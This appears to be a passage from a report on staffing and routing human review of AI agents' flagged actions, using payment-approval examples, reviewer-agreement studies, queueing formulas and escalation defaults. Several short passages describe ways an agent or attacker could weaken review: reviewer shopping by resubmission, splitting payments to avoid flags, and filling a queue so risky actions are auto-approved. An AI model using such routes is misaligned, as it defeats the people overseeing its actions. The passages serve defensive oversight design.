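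Armony and Ward (2010), in *Fair Dynamic Routing in Large-Scale Heterogeneous-Server Systems*, deal with this by requiring a fair division of the workload between faster and slower groups of call-centre workers, then looking for the rule that meets this requirement with the shortest average wait. For large call centres, they propose a rule in which the number of callers in the system determines which group has priority for the next call. In simulations, it outperformed the common practice of choosing the worker who has been idle the longest. Ward and Armony (2013), in *Blind Fair Routing in Large-Scale Service Systems with Heterogeneous Customers and Servers*, extend the problem to callers with different needs. These results don't carry over directly to a team of two, but such a team can also settle on a fair division first and then make waits as short as that division allows.

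Sending hard cases to the best reviewer can penalize that person for being skilled, even when everyone works the same hours. In the earlier example of 20 payments, Ana is expected to make 0.65 errors and Ben 1.90 under a rotation. Giving Ana all six new suppliers reduces the team's total, but her expected errors rise to 0.80 while Ben's fall to 1.00. A manager who looked only at these figures would conclude that Ana had got worse and Ben had improved.

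The company should therefore compare each reviewer's errors with the errors it would expect for the same kinds of payment. It could also count a payment to a new supplier as two reviews, or pay Ana more. Mandelbaum and colleagues cite equity theory, the idea that workers judge fairness by comparing what they get out of a job with what they put in. On that view, Ana might accept harder work if she gets something in return.

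Reviews are difficult to share fairly if the people who need them can choose their reviewers. Engineers at Meta choose who reviews their code changes, and *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rogers, Saleem and colleagues, 2023) found that the work was unevenly distributed. The researchers tested software that considered workload when recommending reviewers to 28,000 engineers. The engineers chose less busy reviewers with reasonable expertise, but often passed over the least busy person, who was at the top of the list. They may have had good reasons, but the work still went to people who were already busy.

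### How much the decision depends on the reviewer

A supplier waiting for a payment has reason to care whether Ana and Ben would make the same decision about approving it, but not how they share their work.

Turan tested how much such judgements can differ by having three language-model personas label the 125 coding-agent actions from the simulation of a tiring reviewer. One persona was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and each labelled every action as safe to run, in need of approval or blocked. The cautious persona labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87, so at least 42 actions, about a third of the set, could run without approval under the pragmatic persona but not under the cautious one.

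Turan measured agreement with *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of pairs of reviewers who agree on an action. Pₑ is the share expected if they had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The three personas had a kappa of 0.52, which would correspond to agreement on 76% of pairs if chance alone would produce 50%. Turan found a kappa of 0.71 between the cautious and compliance personas but only 0.42 between the cautious and pragmatic ones.

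Turan acknowledges that the personas were not people. They were designed to have different attitudes, and the set was weighted towards hard cases, so the test probably exaggerates how much trained colleagues would disagree. The personas also judged whether an action needed approval, which is a slightly different question from whether to approve it.

People who label agents' behaviour for research seem to agree more often. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether an agent had respected the limits on its authority and safety, and they agreed on 128 of 160 cases. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), three people judged the safety of 84 agent actions, and all three agreed on 70. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts assessed 198 outputs of agents that operate phones, and the 95% confidence interval for their two-rater kappa was 0.69 to 0.85.

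A high overall agreement rate can hide a lot of disagreement on difficult cases. For *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people decided whether to allow, warn about, review or refuse requests to an AI model and its possible answers. They agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 labels, but more than half of the labels were for cases that both allowed. Where at least one of them chose something else, they agreed only 68% of the time. Flagged actions are probably more like these harder cases, because the company's rules have already let most harmless actions through.

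How often reviewers agree depends partly on what they are asked to judge. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), four people scored the same sets of agent behaviour. Their scores for the risk of the agent's operations matched 91.5% of the time, but their scores for its helpfulness matched only 49.6%. Reviewers may therefore agree that a payment is risky and still disagree about whether the purchase is worthwhile.

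Specific instructions may help reviewers agree. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people who used a safety criterion written for each case agreed on 210 of 216 cases. The studies used different cases, so the written criteria may not explain all of the difference in agreement. Still, a rule such as "refuse if the bank account is less than 30 days old" leaves Ana and Ben less room to disagree than an instruction to look for anything suspicious.

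### Differences that come from working conditions

The people in these labelling studies had definitions to work from and no agent waiting for an answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) used interviews and a survey to study software practitioners, and found that how closely they monitored an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had. If reviewers at work are similar, they are less consistent than the people in the labelling studies, and a supplier's chances may depend on the time of day as well as the reviewer.

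The design of the approval system can also affect which actions reviewers block. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised the same 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided on every action separately, while others first set standing rules to allow, ask about or never permit certain kinds of action. The share of the seven excessive actions that participants blocked was 20 percentage points lower in the group with standing rules. Most of that group's rules required the system to ask, and participants approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran when it did. A company that wants equal scrutiny should therefore give a stand-in the same screen and rules as the reviewer they replace.

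Reviewers can agree on a wrong decision, however. In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved a dangerous command. Two testers picked at random would have agreed about three-quarters of the time, nearly always on the wrong answer.

A company can check for unequal treatment without knowing which decisions were correct, by comparing how often reviewers refuse randomly assigned payments. If Ana refuses 12% and Ben 4%, about 180 payments each, or just over two days of full-time reviewing, would usually be enough to detect the difference. Equal refusal rates would be less informative, because Ana and Ben could be refusing different payments.

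### Random assignment and expertise

Random assignment gives every supplier the same chance of getting Ana or Ben. For a new supplier, a coin flip between them means a 25% chance of a wrong decision. If Ana reviewed all the new suppliers, each would have a 10% chance, so they would still be treated equally and would all be better off.

This works only while Ana has time. If she can review half of the new suppliers and takes them in order of arrival, a supplier that always sends its invoices late in the day will usually get Ben. Drawing lots for her time among similar cases would be fairer to that supplier, although it would not reduce the total number of errors. The draw requires the payments to be in the queue together. If they are not, the company could give each new supplier an equal chance of Ana's time as it arrives.

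Scientific conferences face a similar choice when they assign papers to reviewers, and some have added randomness to make fraud harder. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) used this randomness to estimate how good the reviews would have been under other assignments. The data came from a workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers and a conference with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. Choosing reviewers whose own papers were more similar to the submission led to better reviews, while randomising the assignment reduced review quality only slightly.

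The best policy is therefore probably to draw at random from the eligible reviewers who are good enough at that kind of action. With thousands of reviewers, several are likely to suit each paper almost equally well. But Ana is more accurate than Ben on new suppliers, so each coin flip between them adds 0.15 expected errors compared with giving all of those actions to Ana. On monthly bills, each flip adds only 0.025.

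### Who picks the reviewer

Neither the agent nor the requester, the person whose request led to the action, should pick the reviewer. If reviewers differed as much as Turan's cautious and pragmatic personas, choosing the pragmatic one would nearly double the number of actions judged safe. A requester might do this deliberately. If an agent's training rewards approvals and Ben approves more often, the agent could also come to favour him without anyone intending it.

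Even with random assignment, an agent could withdraw a payment before anyone decides on it and resubmit it to try for a different reviewer. The software should therefore send resubmissions back to the same reviewer while that person remains eligible. Random assignment can't help if only one reviewer is on duty at a time, but the company can hide the rota from the agent and send some payments to the next shift when their deadlines allow.

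Requesters often know what expertise an action needs, and a complete ban on their input would waste that knowledge. They could say that a contract is in German, for example, as long as the software then chooses among the eligible reviewers who read German. It is much easier to check whether a contract is in German than why a requester prefers a particular reviewer.

### Rotation

Rotation moves people on a schedule between reviewing and other work, or between the kinds of action they review. Mitchell and colleagues propose it to prevent fatigue, along with enforced breaks and shifts that spread high-stakes or long-running oversight among several people. They have not tested how often reviewers should change. Rotation can also share out unpleasant reviews over time, and stops one person from deciding on the same supplier's payments for years.

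Each change of reviewer takes time, because the new reviewer has to learn what has already happened. If that takes ten minutes, changing every hour uses 70 minutes of an eight-hour day, while changing every two hours uses 30. Important context can also get lost. For example, Ana may know that a supplier has promised to send a missing certificate before its next payment, but Ben may approve that payment because nobody told him.

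Rotation can also make decisions less consistent. Even if every supplier gets the same mix of reviewers over a year, Ben might approve one supplier's invoice in March and Ana might refuse an almost identical one from the same supplier in April. Written reasons would help, since Ana could see why Ben approved the earlier invoice and explain what had changed.

A company can avoid some of these problems by changing reviewers between cases. Setting up a new supplier might require approval for its record, its bank details and its first payment, and one reviewer could handle all three. However, a reviewer who has accepted the bank details may be slow to question them when the payment needs approval. For large payments, the company could have a second reviewer look at the original documents before reading the first reviewer's conclusions.

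Rotation also needs spare staff. While Carla is away, Ana and Ben already have more work than they can finish. They can swap the kinds of payment they review, but if either takes a turn at other work, the queue will grow even faster.

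## Waiting times and the number of reviewers needed

Ana and Ben can each review ten actions an hour, but the company's agents raise 24 an hour. However they share the work, the backlog grows by four actions an hour. The company can use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to work out how many reviewers it needs and how long actions will wait for them.

### Utilisation and Little's law

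The *arrival rate*, λ, is the average number of flagged actions that arrive in an hour. The *service rate*, μ, is the average number that one busy reviewer finishes in an hour. With N reviewers on duty, *utilisation* is

ρ = λ / (N × μ)

While Carla is at work, each reviewer is busy for 24 / (3 × 10) = 0.8 of the time, or an average of 48 minutes per hour.

Actions may still have to wait when utilisation is below 1. If one action arrived every two and a half minutes and every review took exactly six minutes, nothing would wait. If all 24 of the hour's actions arrived at once, the last three would wait 42 minutes and the average wait would be 21 minutes, although utilisation would still be 0.8.

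*Little's law* connects the wait with the length of the queue:

L = λ × W

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of actions waiting, λ is the average number arriving per hour and W is the average wait in hours. If a manager usually sees eight actions in the queue and 24 arrive per hour, the average wait is a third of an hour, or 20 minutes. The law holds whatever order the reviewers work in, but only for long-run averages in a queue that isn't growing indefinitely.

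### The Erlang C formula

Little's law can't predict the wait from the number of reviewers. The Erlang C formula can. It takes its name from A. K. Erlang, who modelled calls at Copenhagen's telephone exchange, and Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, applies it to doctors who work with an AI system. Let a = λ / μ, the average number of reviewers that the work keeps busy. The probability that a new action has to wait is

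P = R / (S + R)

where

- R = aᴺ / (N! × (1 − ρ))
- S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

The average wait before a review starts is

W = P / (N × μ − λ)

For the three reviewers, a is 2.4, R is 2.304 / 0.2 = 11.52 and S is 1 + 2.4 + 2.88 = 6.28. P is therefore 11.52 / 17.80, or about 0.65. Dividing P by the team's spare capacity of six actions an hour gives an average wait of 0.108 hours, or about 6.5 minutes. By Little's law, 2.6 actions are waiting on average.

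The formula assumes actions arrive at random, independently of each other. Agents that process a batch of invoices at the end of the month produce bursts instead, which makes the wait longer than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than the average and a few are much longer. With an average of six minutes, 63% of reviews take less than that and 5% take more than 18 minutes.

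The third assumption is that all reviewers share one queue and are interchangeable, which isn't true of Carla's company if some payments exceed $5,000. Suppose six of the 24 actions do. If Carla handles only those and her colleagues handle the other 18, large payments wait nine minutes on average and small ones almost 26. The overall average is about 21 minutes, more than three times the average for a shared queue. Carla could reduce it by taking small payments whenever no large ones are waiting. The calculations below are a best case because they assume that every reviewer may decide every action.

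Sharing a queue helps because no reviewer sits idle while an action waits for somebody else. *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems* (van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart, 2017) compares separate and shared queues in general. If Ana, Ben and Carla each received eight actions an hour in their own queue, the average wait would be 24 minutes instead of 6.5.

Larger teams can also run closer to full capacity. van Leeuwaarden and colleagues describe a square-root rule for staffing:

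N = a + β × √a

The second term is the reserve for random peaks, which grows with β. Having three reviewers for a workload of 2.4 corresponds to a β of about 0.39. With ten times the workload and the same β, the company would need about 26 reviewers, not 30, and the average wait would still fall to under two minutes. But each reviewer would be busy 92% of the time, which leaves less time to recover between reviews.

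At any team size, the wait rises steeply as utilisation approaches 1:

| Utilisation | Average wait with two reviewers | Average wait with three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 3.4 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 0.80 | 10.7 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| 0.90 | 25.6 minutes | 16.3 minutes |
| 0.95 | 55.5 minutes | 36.3 minutes |

A team whose reviewers are idle for a fifth of the day is not necessarily too big. With three reviewers, filling three-quarters of that idle time would make actions wait more than five times as long.

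### After Carla leaves

With two reviewers, capacity is 20 actions an hour and utilisation is 24 / 20 = 1.2. The Erlang C formula no longer applies, because there is no stable average wait. The backlog grows by four actions an hour. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of software teams of people and AI agents, also updates its queue of escalated cases by adding new arrivals to the old backlog and subtracting the cases that people resolve. In the simulation, faster agents create more work for the reviewers, because arrivals rise with the amount of work the agents complete.

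After an eight-hour day without Carla, about 32 extra actions are waiting, and a new one waits more than an hour and a half. When she returns, the team has spare capacity for only six actions an hour, so it needs over five hours to clear the backlog.

Reassignment can't solve this, because moving an action from Ana to Ben lengthens Ben's queue by as much as it shortens Ana's. A better assignment rule can reduce errors or keep a reviewer from sitting idle, but neither Ana nor Ben is idle now. The company has to add review capacity or reduce the number of actions that need review.

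If arrivals fall to 16 an hour, utilisation returns to 0.8 and the average wait settles at about 10.7 minutes. Three reviewers at the same utilisation had a wait of 6.5 minutes, because a larger team copes better with random peaks. Cutting arrivals only to 20 an hour would not be enough, because work would then arrive exactly as fast as Ana and Ben could do it, and they could never make up the time they lost whenever the queue was empty.

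If the company runs 12 agents that each raise two flagged actions an hour, it can cut the total to 16 an hour by pausing the four with the least urgent work. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. Slowing the agents helps only if they then propose fewer actions per hour, because the backlog grows just as fast if every action arrives 20 minutes later.

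Ana and Ben could also work faster. At four minutes per review, they could review 30 actions an hour, and utilisation would be 0.8 again. But *Queue & AI* (2026), which models the time of human reviewers as a single queue, counts the work that returns when a mistake gets past review. Suppose the shorter reviews cause one extra mistake in every 20 actions, and each mistake takes Ana or Ben half an hour to correct. Each hour, they would need 96 minutes for reviews and 36 for corrections. That total of 132 minutes exceeds the 120 they have between them, so the backlog would keep growing.

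Xiao compares doctors who quickly confirm an AI system's diagnosis with doctors who make their own. In the model, confirming takes five minutes and is right 90% of the time, while an independent diagnosis takes ten minutes and is right 95% of the time. For 50 patients an hour, the clinic needs at least five doctors who confirm or nine who diagnose independently. Xiao assumed these values rather than measuring them, but they show how the number of reviewers needed can depend on how thorough the reviews are. A company that plans for ten reviews an hour should check that its reviewers can keep up that pace without skipping the documents. The Erlang C formula also ignores fatigue, which Turan models as a decline in reliability.

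### Tying the flagging rules to the staff

Besanson uses the Erlang C formula in the SARC architecture to connect escalation rules with staffing. Whoever writes a rule that sends actions to a person must also state how long an action can wait. Besanson calls this time limit the reversibility window, although for an action that has not yet run it is a deadline. In one of the paper's examples, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a procurement manager.

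A rule that flags more actions therefore lengthens the wait for review. Suppose a lower spending threshold raises arrivals from 16 to 19 an hour while Ana and Ben are the only reviewers. The workload rises by 19%, but the average wait rises from 10.7 to 55.5 minutes. The person who changes the threshold may work in compliance and never see the queue, so it makes sense to require them to agree the change with whoever draws up the reviewers' rota.

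Besanson treats review as too slow when the average wait exceeds the window. This test is too lenient, because many actions wait longer than average. Under the assumptions of the Erlang C formula, and if reviewers take actions in order of arrival, the share still waiting after t hours is

P × e^(−(N × μ − λ) × t)

With three reviewers, the average wait is 6.5 minutes, but about 24% of the actions would still be waiting when a ten-minute window closed. That share would be somewhat lower if expired actions left the queue, since the others would then move up. For 95% of reviews to start in time, the window would have to be about 26 minutes, plus time for the review itself. A company should base its deadlines on a figure like this rather than on the average.

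When review is too slow, Besanson suggests adding reviewers, blocking that kind of action or tightening the rule so that actions escalate earlier. The last suggestion is confusing, because Besanson also says that tightening a rule sends more actions to review. Escalating earlier can give a reviewer more time for each action, if the agent can predict what it will need. But it doesn't reduce the reviewers' total work, and a rule that catches more actions increases that work.

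Another of Besanson's proposals, giving the agent a summary of the rules so that it can plan around them, is more useful when the queue is overloaded. For example, the agent could find the purchase order before it proposes a payment. Besanson argues that halving the number of escalations in this way can help more than hiring. In the running example, flagged actions wait an average of 3.4 minutes if Ana and Ben receive 12 an hour, compared with 6.5 minutes if the company replaces Carla and the three reviewers receive 24. The company would need to check how the agent achieved the reduction, because splitting large payments into small ones would also produce fewer flags.

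### Letting the queue decide what needs review

The company could also let its software change the flagging threshold during the day. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) study a system that scores each case for risk and sends those above a threshold to a human. They conclude that the best threshold rises as the queue gets longer, because each additional review delays the ones behind it. The threshold should usually fall when the AI becomes less reliable, provided the added risk outweighs the harm from a longer queue.

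They also prove a limit on this approach. Some cases are too risky to leave to the AI, however long the queue is. If these cases arrive faster on average than the reviewers can handle them, every policy must either let the queue grow without bound or leave some of them to the AI. To avoid both, the organisation has to hire more reviewers or turn work away.

Suppose 14 actions an hour normally need a human decision, but 26 do while the AI is misreading a new invoice format, which happens a fifth of the time. The average is 16.4 an hour, below the 20 that Ana and Ben can handle, so the queue is stable in the long run. But while the fault lasts, the queue grows by six actions an hour, and payments with short deadlines may expire.

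*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social media platforms, which receive far more posts than people can review. In 2023, Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers. For each new post, software decides whether to leave it up for now and whether to put it in the review queue. When a reviewer is free, the software also chooses which post they see next.

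Platforms commonly use two fixed thresholds and send a post to a human if its estimated harm lies between them. Lykouris and Weng object that this ignores the length of the queue and the uncertainty of the estimate. For example, two types of post might both have an average harm of zero, but a post of the first type is equally likely to do one point of harm or one point of good per hour, while a post of the second type is equally likely to do ten points of harm or ten points of good. Without a review, mistakes lose the platform an average of half a point per hour for each post of the first type and five points for each post of the second, whether it leaves the posts up or removes them. If people view each post for four hours, the average losses are 2 and 20 points.

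Their algorithm, BACID, sends a post for review if a weighted version of this expected loss exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With a weight of 1, BACID would send a post of the first type only if fewer than two of that type were waiting, and a post of the second type if fewer than 20 were. It chooses the next post to review from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how difficult the type is to review.

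Lykouris and Weng measure how much greater a method's average loss is than that of an idealised system with the same number of reviewers. If posts stay relevant four times as long, the guaranteed limit on BACID's extra loss doubles. In the worst cases, the extra loss from relying on the AI alone or sending every post to a human grows in proportion to that time, so it quadruples.

The model assumes that a reviewer always sees a post's true harm. It also assumes that the platform can act first and a reviewer can correct mistakes later, by restoring a deleted post or taking down a harmful one. If the software approved a payment provisionally, the money might be gone before Ana looked at it. BACID is therefore better suited to reversible actions that have already run than to payments waiting for approval.

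### The KL-PBD threshold

KL-PBD, the algorithm of Saketos and colleagues mentioned earlier, compares the cost of accepting a language model's answer with the cost of an expert's review. If the model's answer has probability h of being right and an error costs E, accepting it costs E × (1 − h) on average. A review costs M, which includes the expert's fee and the expected cost of making the queue longer. The best policy asks for a review only if

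E × (1 − h) > M

or equivalently, if h is below 1 − M/E.

In the paper's main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each case in the queue. The experts finish a waiting case in 35% of rounds. If the queue is empty at the end of a run, a new case has a 65% chance of having to wait, for an average of 1/0.35 ≈ 2.9 rounds. M is therefore 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.03 / 0.35 ≈ 0.31, and the threshold is about 0.69.

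An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected error cost of 0.40, so it goes to the expert. An answer with a 75% chance costs only 0.25 and doesn't. The same calculation for longer queues gives:

| Cases already in the queue | Cost of one more review | Review if the model's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |
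| 8 (full) | no room | never |

With two cases already waiting, the system accepts the answer that has a 60% chance of being right. These thresholds apply to the last case of a run. Thresholds for earlier cases are the same or lower, because an extra review can also delay cases that haven't arrived yet.

Because the system has to learn the model's accuracy as it goes, Saketos and colleagues measure its *regret*, which is how much worse it does than a policy that knows the accuracy from the start. In the worst case, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases. With 100 times as many cases, total regret is about ten times as large, so regret per case falls to about a tenth. When the model's accuracy is clearly above or below the threshold at every level of confidence, total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases. They also prove that no other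 algorithm can do substantially better in general.

The tests of KL-PBD used mathematics problems and medical exam questions, with small language models and simulated experts. The system estimated the model's confidence by generating 20 answers to each question and counting how many agreed. This worked reasonably well for mathematics. On the medical questions, when all 20 answers agreed, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. A rule that treated the agreement rate as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of a faster-learning variant of KL-PBD on these questions. On the mathematics problems, the same rule was competitive with KL-PBD itself.

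The paper assumes that experts make no mistakes. If they do, a review is worth less than the formula gives. Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right and the expert 85%. A review then reduces the expected error cost by 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, which is less than the review's own cost of 0.31, so the system should accept the model's answer even when the queue is empty.

A more serious problem is that KL-PBD accepts every answer when the queue is full, however likely the answer is to be wrong. On a medical exam question the result is a wrong answer, but with an agent's payment it could be an irreversible loss. To get a fraudulent payment through, someone could first fill the queue with eight doubtful but harmless requests.

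Raising the penalty for an error doesn't fix this. If the penalty were 100 instead of 1, the system would ask for a review whenever the queue was empty and the model was less than 99.7% certain to be right, but it would still accept the model's answer when the queue was full. A company that used KL-PBD for irreversible actions would have to replace that rule with a default of not running the action. It could still let the queue influence which reversible actions get a review.

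### Priority and starvation

A company that can't shorten every wait can decide which actions wait longest. Suppose 16 actions arrive per hour for Ana and Ben, and six of them are urgent. If the reviewers always take urgent actions first but finish any review they have started, the standard formulas for priority queues give these averages:

| Order of review | Urgent actions | Other actions | All actions |
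|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 10.7 minutes | 10.7 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| Urgent first | 3.0 minutes | 15.2 minutes | 10.7 minutes |

When both kinds of review take equally long, giving one kind priority shifts waiting time to the other but doesn't change the overall average wait.

It can also hide an overload. If 24 actions arrive per hour and six are urgent, the urgent ones still wait only about four minutes. The backlog builds up entirely among the other 18, because Ana and Ben have time to review only 14 of those each hour. A manager who tracks only urgent payments would see nothing wrong. If the company adds a third, low-priority group and the two higher groups produce 20 actions an hour, the reviewers will almost never reach the low-priority actions. Queueing specialists call this *starvation*. This may not matter for a request to tidy up old files, but a small supplier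 could go unpaid for weeks because its invoices never count as urgent.

The usual remedy is to raise an action's priority as it ages. A simple version treats urgent actions as if they had arrived earlier, say by 60 minutes, and reviews everything in order of adjusted arrival time. No action can then be overtaken by one that arrived more than an hour later. For example, an ordinary payment that arrives at two o'clock goes ahead of any urgent one that arrives after three.

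BACID chooses the type with the longest queue, which also protects neglected work, because items of a type that nobody reviews accumulate until that type's turn comes. This helps rare types less. A single unusual contract could wait a long time if there are always several monthly bills in the queue, so the company would also need a limit on how long any item can wait.

Reviewing the action with the earliest deadline first works well while the reviewers can keep up. When they can't, they may spend their time on payments that expire before they finish, while others they could have saved get closer to their deadlines. Taking the shortest reviews first lowers the average wait, but it can delay long contracts indefinitely, and those may most need careful review. Whichever order the company chooses, the agent and the requester shouldn't be able to set an action's priority themselves, because they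 would soon mark everything urgent.

Raising an action's priority as it ages doesn't add capacity either. If 24 actions arrive for every 20 that Ana and Ben can review, old ordinary payments eventually move ahead of new urgent ones, and the wait grows for both groups until some actions reach their deadlines before anyone has reviewed them.

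## Complete coverage when no authorised reviewer is free

With 24 flagged actions arriving per hour and two reviewers who can together decide 20, about four actions an hour will eventually reach their deadlines undecided, however the company divides the work. The company has to decide in advance what happens to these actions.

*Coverage* is the share of flagged actions that reach a valid decision by their deadline. Here it cannot stay above 20/24, or 83%. (Papers on selective classification, in which a model may decline to answer, use the word for the share of cases decided automatically.)

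*Complete coverage* means that by the deadline for each flagged action, either an eligible reviewer has approved or refused it, or the software has applied a default outcome that the company declared beforehand. The company can therefore have complete coverage even if its reviewers decide only 83% of the actions.

The default has to be declared because an action can also end by accident. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services' guidance on building agents, describes a service that ends an agent's session after 15 minutes if the program stops answering health checks. A badly written program might stop answering because it is waiting for a reviewer. The pending payment could then disappear without being approved, refused or handled by the default.

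### Four rules that guarantee an ending

Four rules together are enough for complete coverage:

1. Every undecided action has one named owner at a time, who must be eligible, and only the owner can decide it.
2. Each owner has a time limit, after which the action moves on.
3. The list of owners is finite, and an action never returns to someone who has already had it.
4. When the last owner's time runs out, the software applies a default outcome without needing anyone's help.

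Suppose the list has n owners with time limits t₁ to tₙ, and an action arrives with a time D left until its deadline. Each owner decides it, passes it on early or runs out of time. Because the action never goes back, the last owner's time ends no later than t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ after it arrived. The software then applies the default. Every action therefore ends by its deadline if

t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ ≤ D

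The limits have to include the time needed to notify the next owner.

Suppose a $20,000 payment arrives at 2:00 and is due at 5:00, so D is 180 minutes. Carla, who has delegated enough authority to Ben, has 30 minutes to decide. Ben then has 45 minutes, and the finance director has 60. These limits add up to 135 minutes, so the default applies at 4:15 at the latest. If the company added another director with an hour to decide, the total would be 195 minutes, and the payment could still be waiting at 5:00. Fixed limits would also be too long for a payment due in an hour. The software could instead give the three owners a sixth, a quarter and a third of the available time, which would be 10, 15 and 20 minutes for the one-hour payment.

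A single timer that refused every undecided action at its deadline would also guarantee an outcome, but the list of owners gives people a chance to decide first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person or role that owns each decision, because otherwise no one is accountable for the outcome of an escalation. A role may be too vague if several people hold it, since Ana and Ben could each leave a payment assigned to "payment reviewers" for the other. Having a single owner also lets the software ignore Carla's answer if it arrives after the payment has moved to Ben, so they can't give conflicting decisions.

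Loops can arise by accident, for example if Ana's out-of-office rule forwards her requests to Ben and his forwards them back. A less obvious loop can occur in an algorithm in Besanson's SARC architecture, which restarts its checks whenever a manager edits a purchase order. An order reduced from €60,000 to €55,000 is still above the €50,000 threshold, so the software escalates it again and allows another ten minutes. Checking the edited order is sensible, but the algorithm doesn't limit the number of rounds, so all rounds should share the original deadline.

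### Why these rules don't guarantee good review

An action can pass through the whole list without anyone opening it. If Carla, Ben and the finance director are all busy, the $20,000 payment spends 135 minutes in their queues and then the default applies. A longer list helps only if it includes someone who has time. Time limits can also waste reviewers' work, because if Ben's limit runs out four minutes into a six-minute review, the finance director has to start again. The software could let an owner who has opened an action finish the review if the deadline allows.

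Reviewers may also decide on time but carelessly. In the model in *Queue & AI*, a reviewer glances at an AI system's draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error and checks it properly only if the risk seems high enough. A simplified version, which assumes that a proper check finds every error, is to check when

π × K > θ × h

where π is the estimated chance of an error, K the loss if it gets through, h the length of a proper check in hours and θ the cost of an hour of the reviewer's time. This cost rises with the queue, because other tasks have to wait during the check.

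Suppose an error would cost $4,000 and a check takes six minutes. On a quiet morning, when θ is $200 an hour, the check costs $20 and is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 0.5%. On a busy afternoon, when θ is $2,000 an hour, the same check costs $200, so the chance has to be above 5%. A payment with a 2% chance of being fraudulent would get a proper check in the morning and only a glance in the afternoon, but the approval log would show a decision both times.

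*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output, deals with this by fixing the total review time in each period. New submissions join a backlog, and reviewers work through it in order of arrival until the time is used up. This limits their workload however many submissions arrive, so they have time to review properly. Submissions above the limit can take a separate route that requires identity verification. That route also has limited capacity, so a second queue forms if too many submissions take it. The same would happen at Carla's company if it sent four surplus actions an hour to a finance director who had time for two.

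### Choosing a default outcome

The main choices are to refuse the action, approve it or keep holding it. Their effects depend on the action:

| Undecided action | Refuse | Approve | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $12,000 to a new supplier | The supplier waits and may charge a late fee | If the invoice is forged, the money is probably gone | The supplier waits and doesn't know why |
| Delete old customer files | The files take up space for longer | A mistake may destroy records permanently | Little harm for weeks |
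| Switch a failing order system to its backup | Customers can't place orders | Orders continue, unless the agent has misread the fault | Customers can't place orders |

Refusal is usually the right default for an irreversible payment. Besanson requires this default for every action that software sends to a person, under a rule called *bounded escalation*. The queue must be short enough to meet the action's declared time limit, and the system must deny the action if nobody answers in time. Besanson argues that escalation without a bound "is not human oversight; it is deferred autonomy". The company deploying the system sets the time limit with its lawyers and the manager responsible for that part of the business.

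In Besanson's algorithm, the agent makes a new plan after a manager's refusal, but a missed deadline ends its whole run. An agent working through 50 invoices would stop at the first one that nobody reviewed. It seems better to refuse only that payment and let the agent continue with the others.

Refusal can be dangerous when the flagged action is an urgent repair. For critical infrastructure, Besanson suggests escalating any action that affects a system's redundancy, or backup capacity. An agent at a waterworks would then need an engineer's approval to start a backup pump. If the main pump failed while the engineer was unreachable, a refusal could leave people without water.

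The waterworks could instead authorise this one repair in advance. For example, it might allow the agent to start the backup pump if the pressure falls below a set level and nobody answers within five minutes. Blycha and colleagues call such a rule judgment written in advance and compare it to setting the price at which to sell shares. A person with authority has consented to the specific step, so the software isn't treating silence as approval.

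The rule may still omit something important, such as the possibility that someone is repairing the backup pump. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that an emergency bypass have a named owner, a reason, a defined scope, a record of the evidence available at the time and a required follow-up. At the waterworks, the follow-up might require an engineer to inspect both pumps within two hours.

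A general default of approval is much harder to defend, because it treats a reviewer's absence as consent. Besanson points out that escalation rules would then have no effect just when reviewers were overloaded, which is the opposite of what the AI Act's human oversight requirement is meant to achieve.

Approving undecided payments by default can attract fraud, even when it looks cheaper on average. The $4,000 payment has a 2% chance of being fraudulent and a $100 fee for paying late, so refusing it costs 0.98 × $100 = $98 on average, and approving it costs 0.02 × $4,000 = $80. But the 2% figure comes from a time when a person might look at any payment. If fraudsters learn that undecided payments go through, they will send forged invoices when the reviewers are busy. Once more than about 2.4% of undecided payments are fraudulent, approving them costs more on average than refusing them.

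Holding an action only postpones the choice. In Tallam's architecture, an escalation suspends the agent until somebody responds, and the definition includes no time limit. AWS lists approval workflows without timeouts or escalation paths among common mistakes, because agents can stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. It recommends limiting how long the workflow waits for approval. When the limit expires, the workflow can notify secondary reviewers, escalate to management or fall back to a safe default, typically blocking the operation.

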